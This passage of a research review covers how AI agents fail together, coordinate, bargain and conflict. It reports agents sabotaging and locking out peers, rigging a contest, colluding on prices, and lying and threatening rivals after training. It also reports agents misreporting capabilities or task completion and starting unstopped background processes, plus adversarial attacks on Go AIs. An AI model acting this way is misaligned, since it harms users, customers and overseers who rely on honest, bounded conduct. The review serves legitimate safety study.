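When failures are rare, ρ has almost the same effect as β. If two leading models each failed once in 1,000 tasks and their errors had a correlation of 0.42, they would fail together about once in 2,400 tasks, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because the 0.42 comes from tests where errors are common, and the correlation may differ for rare failures.

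Part of the agreement between models may come from mistakes in the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, and on seven of those at least 36 chose the same wrong answer, partly because the test itself was flawed. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but a mistake in the answer key still adds an error to all their scores. More accurate models could therefore seem to share more errors than they do.

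The results also depend on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although several other models were very similar to each other. Two models may therefore catch each other's mistakes on one task but miss the same mistakes on another.

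Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3 per cent). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer such failures.

The evidence suggests that more capable models agree more often when they are wrong, though we can't yet say how much of this comes from the models and how much from the tests. Nearly all of the evidence comes from models answering questions, and nobody has measured how often agents from different developers misjudge the same encounter.

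### Making agents fail separately

An owner could use several different models and combine their answers. If N estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. At the forecasting study's correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

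A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model that was.

Disagreement can still be useful as a signal to stop. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. The railway didn't need to know which program was right. This method requires a safe way to stop, and it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

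Models from different companies can make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family didn't reduce the errors it shared with the model it was meant to complement. The model from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two Qwen models made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. The checkers whose errors differed most helped most, though the comparison covered only six arrangements.

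A weaker checker may therefore be better than a strong one if its errors are less correlated with the agent's. Suppose an agent and its checker each fail once in 1,000 tasks, with a correlation of 0.42. Both then fail on the same task about once in 2,400. With a checker that fails four times as often but has a correlation of only 0.07 with the agent, both fail about once in 7,000 tasks. However, the weaker checker would probably raise more false alarms, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* notes that more independent judges don't always produce the most accurate vote.

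Agents can also work from different information. Two drones that both rely on cameras may miss each other in fog, but if one had radar, it could still detect the other. Similarly, a software agent checking another agent's work could read the original customer request instead of relying on that agent's summary.

Agents with different information don't always combine it well, however. Anthropic gave each agent in a group of four some facts that the others lacked, so the group could find the right answer only by pooling them. Groups of Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. When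 one agent checks another's work, one precaution is to have the checker record its own judgement before it sees the other's.

Random tie-breaking helps when agents need to make different choices and it doesn't matter which agent makes which. Suppose two identical drones stop at opposite ends of a gap wide enough for one. Each picks "wait" or "go" at random and tells the other, and they repeat this until their choices differ. The chance that they are still stuck after ten tries is 1 in 1,024. In the job queue, an agent could wait for a random time after each refusal, doubling the average wait each time. Starting from a thirtieth of a second, the average would reach 34 seconds after ten doublings.

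The random number should come from outside the language model, because models usually choose their words partly at random already, and 18 agents still chose the same name. Adding an agent's identity number to its branch name would also work, as TCAS uses transponder addresses to settle which aircraft climbs. Neither method would have helped the cars in Phoenix, which needed to predict the pickup's path correctly.

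### What identical agents make easier

Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions in Phoenix and finished on 12 January, according to its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). One correction covered the whole fleet. If 444 cars had run 20 different programs, fewer might have had the fault, but engineers would have had to check all 20 programs and might have needed several corrections. They would also have had to test 210 pairings of programs instead of one, including each program paired with itself.

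Agents that have to coordinate often benefit from being alike. In the emergency-vehicle experiment by Hammond and colleagues, untrained copies of one model did far better than copies trained on opposite conventions. Designers therefore have reason to give agents the same conventions but different ways of making judgements. Two delivery firms could use the same right-of-way rule, so that each drone knows what the other will do, but different software to detect drones, so that both firms are less likely to miss the same drone.

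Even separate generations of a product can share a fault. Waymo's software recall over a problem with flooded roads covered both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

If an owner can correct every agent at once, a bad update can break them all. The owner can reduce that risk by updating 10 cars out of 1,000 and waiting before updating the rest. This catches faults that appear every day, but a fault that appears only around a pickup being towed backwards at an angle will probably stay hidden until every car has the new software.

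## Do more intelligent agents coordinate better?

Copies of one program can follow the same conventions, but agents that meet on a public road or network often have different makers. If they were intelligent enough, they might coordinate without being given a shared rule.

### Two equally good solutions

Suppose two drones from different makers meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each can move to its own left or its own right.

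| | Second drone moves left | Second drone moves right |
|---|---|---|
| First drone moves left | They pass | They collide |
| First drone moves right | They collide | They pass |

A drone that reasons perfectly will see that it has to move aside, but it can't work out which way. It does best by choosing the same side as the other drone, and nothing in the table favours either side. Both safe outcomes are Nash equilibria, because neither drone gains by changing its choice alone. If each drone picks a side at random, they collide half the time, however intelligent they are.

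The agents need information that isn't in the payoff table, such as a convention, a message or the memory of an earlier meeting. More intelligent agents may be better at finding this information. For example, a drone might notice that cars in this country keep right and guess that an oncoming drone will keep right too. But this only works if the other drone makes the same guess.

Two copies of one program that meet head-on would probably both move to their own left or both to their own right, and so pass safely. Copies have more trouble when they need to make different choices, such as when only one can use a charging point. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) point out that agents which reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice, so unpredictability can make a group safer.

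### Seven small models and a scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested seven agents competing for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, an agent either requested the resource or held back. If there were more requests than places, the system overloaded, and agents that had held back gained a point while those that had made a request lost one. Otherwise, agents that had made a request gained a point and those that had held back lost one.

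Each agent's language model saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. From that prediction, a separate program calculated q, the forecast chance that there would be enough room. The agent then made a request with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Here p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

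| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Choose at random, independently of each other |
| 2 | Use identical models and learn by adjusting p |
| 3 | Use different models and don't learn |
| 4 | Use different models and learn |
| 5 | Use different models, learn, and form groups with similar agents |

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads. When it could serve more, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads. The pattern was similar with 11 and 15 agents. When the resource could serve only one agent, the level 5 system overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time.

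These results don't show that intelligence makes overloads more common. The models have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they only continued a list of numbers. Johnson chose them because small devices without a reliable internet connection might run models of that size. "Sophistication" here means diversity, learning and grouping, and the models at level 5 were no more intelligent than those at level 3.

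The designer also gave Level 1 an unusual advantage by matching its agents' demand to capacity. Each agent made requests with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The next table compares that baseline with seven agents that each flip a fair coin. Both columns follow from the binomial formula.

| Places | Overloads at level 1 | Overloads with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
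| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that decide by coin flip do worse than the baseline with three places or fewer and better with four or more, and Johnson's crossover is at the same point. Any group whose agents make requests about half the time would show much the same pattern, whether or not it used language models. When there were plenty of places, the level 5 agents made only three or four requests per round on average, so they avoided overloads partly by leaving places empty.

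Some of the overload also comes from the design. Three of the seven agents started with p below one half, so they acted mostly against their own forecasts. If the forecast chance of enough room is 10 per cent, an agent with p = 0 makes a request 90 per cent of the time. Three such agents would overload a single place in 97 per cent of rounds, even if no other agent made a request.

The 84.2 per cent win rate overstates how often the agents got to use the resource. The system had room in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points came from rounds in which agents won by holding back. If the resource were a charging point, these agents would have gone without charging in most rounds.

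Forming groups cut overloads by about 12 percentage points when there were two places, because it limited how many agents acted together. It made overloads slightly more common when there were plenty of places.

### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with larger models and told the agents how many places and competitors there were. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Agents that decided by flipping coins would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

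The coin is a demanding standard because the researchers told the agents to maximise their own scores, not to prevent overloads. A request wins if at most one of the other three agents makes one too, and holding back wins only if all three do. If every agent makes a request with the same probability p, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

This gives a p of about 0.65, and four agents that play this way overload the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as rational, self-interested agents might without communicating. The larger models did worse, even though agents could avoid overloads altogether by taking turns.

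Mori and Johnson warn that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models. The personalities they gave the agents had a much greater effect than model size. In groups of three larger models competing for one place, optimists overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds and cautious agents in 25 per cent.

Two of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. In its large-model experiments with four agents, it classifies 19 of the 20 agents as a type that took part in overloads in about 21 per cent of rounds on average. But at least three of the four agents must make requests to overload two places, so if overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent took part in one in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Unless the figures come from different runs, one of them is probably wrong.

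### When every agent expects the others to move

Predicting what others will do can make crowding worse if everyone makes the same prediction. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents, all using a small GPT-5.4 model, chose between two identical roads every day. A journey on a road with n agents took 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes, so an equal split gave everyone a 60-minute journey.

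| Daily message to the agents | Average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded, and a warning that others might switch to it | 95 minutes |

Without a warning, nearly all the agents on the slow road switched the next day, which moved the congestion to the other road. With the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on one road. An agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few did, even when the researchers extended the experiment to 100 days.

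The agents appear to have reasoned that everyone else would follow the tip, so they should avoid the recommended road. An agent that thought one step further would have expected the others to avoid that road and would have taken it. But if all 50 had done the same, they would have crowded the recommended road instead. Random choices would have given an average journey of 60.8 minutes, shorter than the average under any of the four messages.

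The roads were less crowded when the agents had different information. In groups of 20, journeys averaged 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did.

Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

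Two other model families also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't get stuck on one road as much as the main model did without reasoning. Switching on the main model's reasoning mode also made it get stuck less. More capable agents may therefore be better able to avoid getting stuck this way, although the next experiment suggests that reasoning isn't a general remedy.

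### Nine jobs for two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari also tested current models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), using a problem where the agents had accurate information but still interfered with each other. They gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable.

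An agent first had to discover that the failed server had recovered. In one test, two models given only the basic rules never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that a failed server might recover, and gave the agents a more detailed status report. After these changes, Claude Haiku 5.5 tried the server 99 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 58 per cent.

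The researchers also set up a final round with nine unfinished jobs. The recovered server could do six and the other server could do two, so the agents could finish eight of the nine. Every agent saw a record showing that the recovered server had just completed a job.

Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in their reasoning modes, sent nearly every job to the recovered server and finished about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen the recovered server with a probability of about 0.74, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average, more than any of the five models did. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents were waiting didn't solve the problem.

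The researchers then showed each agent a random number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
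| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving agents different numbers helped because Sol and Gemini based their choices partly on the number. In an earlier test, Sol never picked the smaller server when given a number below 0.7, but picked it in 44 of 66 decisions when given 0.7 or higher. Agents with different numbers therefore spread out across the servers. With a shared number, the whole group tended to choose the same server, and seven of the 24 Sol groups sent most of their jobs to the server that could handle only two jobs.

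Across all groups, Sol sent about the same share of jobs to each server whether or not the numbers were shared. The gain came entirely from agents in the same group making different choices. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the number, so a designer can't assume this trick will work with every model.

An explicit rule was more dependable for some models. When the researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and all others to use the recovered one, Sol and Haiku followed the rule and finished an average of 7.46 of the eight jobs. They didn't always finish all eight because some groups had more agents below 0.22 than others. Even an unintelligent scheduler could finish all eight every time by assigning each job to a server.

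Crowding doesn't always cause losses. When only six jobs were waiting, or when the agents had another round to finish the work, Haiku still sent every job to the recovered server and lost nothing.

### Building software together

Newer models have improved much more at combining their work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using shared code and a forum. Agents proposed code changes, and a group merged the ones it accepted into the main version.

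Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two oldest of the five models, merged a much smaller share of their proposals as the groups grew. In the groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 proposals and the Opus 4.6 agents made 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of their proposals.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to files they had written themselves, so they had fewer encounters. Sonnet 5 agents often edited each other's files and still merged most of their changes, which suggests that they resolved more of their encounters. This difference matters for work that agents can't easily divide, because if a change to one part of a program affects every other part, keeping to separate files only postpones the conflict.

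None of the groups made a good game. The games ran at unplayable speeds and had incomprehensible controls. A high merge rate shows that the agents avoided interfering with each other's work, but it doesn't show that they made something useful together.

Coordination made less difference when agents didn't depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, share their findings on a forum and review each other's work. Groups of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, far more than agents working separately, but they also used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. Where both methods searched the same code, they found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of computing. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods found more flaws than either did alone.

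### Sharing facts and checking them

Newer models are also better at pooling information. In Anthropic's test, groups of four agents had to pool their facts to choose between two options. Mythos 5 groups were right far more often than groups of the other models, which were right at most 36 per cent of the time. The other models did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the facts all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, and the groups tended to settle on it before the agents shared the decisive facts.

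Anthropic ran 400 trials per model and found that more intelligent models did better. Even with Mythos 5, dividing a decision among several agents produced worse results than giving a single agent all the facts, but the gap was much smaller than for the other models.

Models have also become better at spotting unreliable sources. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the lies by noticing contradictions between the reports. When the scout lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

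Agents rarely seem to look for evidence to check a claim, though they don't need to do so to notice a contradiction between reports. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and tools worked for different people or organisations. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes repeated another agent's calculation, but the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another's factual claim.

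In one run, an agent said it had no access to the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this, and no agent tried again.

Agents also often failed to ask each other for help. The main factor was whether the task said that another agent had the missing documents. For example, an agent preparing an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent on the list had it and nobody had asked for it. Lead agents often submitted the work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

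Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to reveal failures and don't claim that these happen equally often in ordinary use. Still, they found no checks in 2,500 runs, which is strong evidence that current agents don't check on their own initiative. A company could require checks, for example by having its payment system look up an invoice before releasing money, whatever the agents have told each other.

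### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) drew up an earlier list of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agent teams at work into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups they fall into:

- **System design:** Agents depart from their assigned role or task, or have no rule for when to stop.
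- **Misalignment between agents:** Agents restart a conversation, drift away from the task or ignore what others have told them.
- **Checking:** Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong.

Some failures depend on how people arrange the team. Suppose five agents work in a chain, and each adds an error 2 per cent of the time. If nobody catches the errors, about 10 per cent of the results will contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵). A check that catches nine out of ten errors at each step reduces this to 1 per cent. If instead all five agents do the whole task and vote on a right-or-wrong answer, the majority is wrong less than 0.01 per cent of the time. The voting figure assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is unlikely if the agents are built on similar models.

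Each arrangement can also fail in its own way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams that estimated probabilities. Agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In a chain, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. A team that had to reach consensus drifted towards a middle figure. These are single cases, so they don't show which arrangement fails most often.

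An error can also grow as it passes between agents. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents based on various models share a group chat and work towards common goals. The agents built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the website was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's staff were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

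According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone wouldn't fix every failure in their taxonomy. Kozobarich expects better models to make fewer basic mistakes but thinks many failures arise from the group.

The experiments on newer models only partly support this. In the fantasy game, Anthropic tried assigning roles and appointing a chief executive. Neither made much difference, but the choice of model made a large one. In the server experiment, however, all five models left capacity unused, and two of them spread out only after a change in what the agents saw. Better models seem to help more when agents can see and respond to each other's work than when they must choose simultaneously without knowing what the others will do.

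### Conversations that don't end

Two agents can waste resources indefinitely by replying to each other, even if neither makes a mistake. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to cause this with agents that had their own e-mail accounts, files and chat channels.

In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers told two agents, both running the model Kimi K2.5, to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The project's website, which links to the logs, reports that the agents did this for about an hour and then stopped on their own. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, without being asked to. Another version of the paper says that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The shorter figure is more credible, based on the logs.

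In another attempt, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. The other agent worked out what was happening but didn't intervene, and the confused agent recovered after about six minutes.

Some of the waste continued after the conversations ended. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no instruction to stop, then reported that the job was done. Shapira and colleagues say that more recent models avoid many kinds of looping, but that reasoning models can get into loops of their own, for instance by repeatedly returning to an ambiguity they can't resolve.

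The researchers set up these loops on purpose, so we can't tell from them how often agents get into loops on their own. Owners can prevent the damage without waiting for better models, because a limit on the number of messages, or an expiry time on every background program, would end a loop however capable the agents were.

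## What happens when agents have conflicting goals or attack each other

A limit on messages can end a pointless conversation because neither agent gains by continuing it. A dispute is harder to end if each agent gains when the other concedes. But both sides usually lose something by fighting, so two agents that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it without fighting.

### The deal that both sides prefer to a fight

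In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to settle their disputes without fighting. His argument applies to any two sides that can bargain or fight, including AI agents that work for rival firms.

Suppose A and B have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. For each of them,

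value of fighting = 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting. More generally, suppose A wins with probability p, and the fight costs A and B the shares a and b of whatever they are fighting over. Both then prefer to settle if A's share is between p − a and p + b. This range is wider when a fight would cost more, and as long as fighting costs something, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

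The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. If the prize can't be divided, they could draw lots or take turns. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. A lottery, for example, settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the outcome.

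### Hidden strength

A side that doesn't know how strong its rival is may offer too little to avoid a fight. Suppose A makes one final offer to B without knowing whether B is ordinary or strong. An ordinary B wins half of its fights with A, and a strong B wins 90 per cent. Fighting is worth $30 to an ordinary B and $70 to a strong one.

| A's offer to B | If B is ordinary | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
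| $31 | B accepts and A keeps $69 | B fights and A loses $10 on average |
| $71 | B accepts and A keeps $29 | B accepts and A keeps $29 |

If a quarter of A's rivals are strong, the low offer earns A about $49 on average (0.75 × 69 − 0.25 × 10), compared with $29 for the high one. If A is perfectly rational, it therefore makes the low offer and fights in a quarter of its disputes. Each fight is wasteful, because a strong B would have accepted $71, leaving A $39 better off.

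If B says it is strong, A learns nothing, because an ordinary B would say the same. It would gain $40 if A believed it. Fearon argues that a lack of information can't explain a war on its own, because the two sides could talk. An explanation also has to show why the sides can't believe each other, and the usual reason is that each gains by exaggerating.

### A promise that will not last

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them would later break the deal. Suppose A and B are dividing $100 a week for ten weeks. A fight costs each side $100, and the winner takes all the remaining money. A would win 90 per cent of the time today but only 30 per cent after B upgrades its software next week.

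Fighting today is worth $800 to A (0.9 × 1,000 − 100) and nothing to B (0.1 × 1,000 − 100). Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave A $900 over the ten weeks and B $100. But once B has upgraded, fighting for the remaining $900 is worth $530 to B (0.7 × 900 − 100), so B would break its promise. A would then get at most $100 in the first week and, if B could dictate terms, $170 after that, so A does better by attacking today.

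Neither side has made a mistake or misunderstood the other. B could prevent the fight by paying A most of the money in advance, but only if B already had it. Fearon gives this explanation for preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one. The shift in power alone doesn't cause the war, because the two could still make a deal if the rising power could bind itself to keep it.

### Which of these obstacles intelligence removes

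More intelligent agents should disagree less about who would win, because they reason better. If A and B were each certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100, and no split could satisfy both. Two sides with the same information can disagree like this because battles are complicated and they reason about them imperfectly, which Fearon calls bounded rationality.

Better judgement also reduces fights caused by hidden strength. Suppose A learns to recognise whether a rival is ordinary or strong, and is right 90 per cent of the time. A then makes the high offer to every rival that looks strong and the low offer to the rest. It fights only the strong rivals that it mistakes for ordinary ones, so the share of rivals it fights falls from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent. However, this gives ordinary rivals a reason to look strong, and more intelligent rivals may be better at pretending.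 If every ordinary rival could imitate a strong one perfectly, A would learn nothing from appearances and would fight as often as before.

Intelligence doesn't solve the commitment problem. A more capable agent would only see sooner that the other was going to break its promise. Fearon asked why perfectly rational states might fight, so the two obstacles to agreement he found, hidden information and unreliable promises, can remain however intelligent the agents are. To remove them, agents would need a way to prove what they know and what they will do.

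### Agents that can read each other's code

Software might offer such a proof, because one program can read another's code before they interact. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no player can do better by replacing only its own program.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Betraying scores higher whatever the other player does, so two rational players who choose once, without seeing each other's plans, end up with 1 point each.

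Now suppose each player submits a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise betray". Two copies of this program get 3 points each. A player who submits a different program is betrayed and gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. In the upgrade example, B could publish a program that keeps giving A its share, and A would not need to attack.

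*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes several attempts to make this idea practical. The rule above fails if the other program behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. Programs that cooperate after proving that the other will cooperate have worked only in a specially designed logical language. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

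A program could also simulate its opponent, but the opponent may be simulating it in turn, and neither would ever finish. One remedy is to add randomness. Suppose each program cooperates immediately 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average, and both cooperate. However, a program that always betrays can exploit each of them 10 per cent of the time.

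Language models may be able to read code that formal methods can't handle. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84 per cent with all the other names scrambled too. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

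These programs came from a public library, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to mislead a reader. To study deception, the researchers had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games, where each copy could see its opponent's previous program. They told some copies to deceive their opponents where it would help. Only those copies wrote programs with feints, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

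Glass replaced code with short documents in plain language. Nine strategies took turns deciding whether to share a sum of money with another strategy or keep it all, after a language model had read both strategies' documents. The strategy that shared only with strategies that would share with it came first. The one that always kept the money came last, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. The payoffs strongly favoured cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

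The model in this tournament applied every document faithfully, so no strategy could publish one document and follow another. Outside the tournament, B could show A a generous program today and run a different one next week, unless someone they both trusted controlled the computer. Many agents also have no short program to show, because a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights that nobody can read like code.

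The ability to commit can also make conflict worse, because an agent can use it to make threats. If A publishes the rule "fight unless I get $69", B does better by accepting $31 than by fighting. But if both publish that rule at the same moment, they demand $138 between them and have to fight.

### Three agents, one program to rewrite

Anthropic tested what current models do when their instructions conflict. In each run, three copies of one model had four hours to rewrite the same Python program. Each had instructions to use a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times for each model.

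Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own work so that the others would leave it alone. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** One agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** All but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** All the agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
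- **No settlement:** The agents were still in conflict when the time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflicting instructions to each other and asked a person to decide.

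This is an easy case in Fearon's terms because the agents had little reason to lie about their private information (their instructions). One honest message could reveal that nobody was hostile, and the newer models were better at working that out.

All the models, including the more capable ones, sabotaged each other before they reached truces. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic says this often happened with its Mythos models, and concludes that a more capable model can use force sooner without being better at cooperating. A truce may come too late for an owner whose work has already been lost.

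In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which each would write its own version and the fastest would win. This is like Fearon's lottery for a prize that nobody can divide. The contest also gave agents a renewed incentive to mislead, and the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. If the users had been rival companies, they might have objected. Copies of one model may also trust each other more easily than agents from different developers would.

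### Lies and secret agreements

Anthropic also tested agents with an informant who did have a reason to lie. In the route-choosing task with the lying scout, nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Anthropic compared the agent's choices with two simple rules: trust every report, or ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule in all three types of task Anthropic tried.

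The lying scout followed a script and lied at a fixed rate. An opponent that chose when to lie could be honest about small matters until the agent trusted it, then lie once about something nobody else could check. The agent's average accuracy would look good until then.

An agent that trusted its peers less would catch more lies but would also ignore more honest dissenters. In Anthropic's fact-pooling test, for example, a group had to believe an agent whose evidence went against the majority. Anthropic suggests that agents need something like the reputations and courts that help people decide whom to believe.

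Agents can avoid conflict by colluding at everyone else's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each buying it at the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk in private, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents used the public price list to match each other's prices to the penny.

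Suppose four sellers pay $10 for each item and split 100 sales a round equally at a price of $15, so each earns $125 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 makes all 100 sales and earns $499, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to $10, nobody earns anything after that. Undercutting therefore pays only if the game ends within a few rounds. Agents that plan further ahead should find it easier to keep prices high, even without communicating. This harms customers without causing any collisions, because they pay $5 too much for every item.

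Training agents to resist exploitation may also make them deceptive and aggressive. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

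### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

An attacker doesn't need to be more capable than its victim. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players enclose territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

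KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an attacking program that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would play in any position. This training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training.

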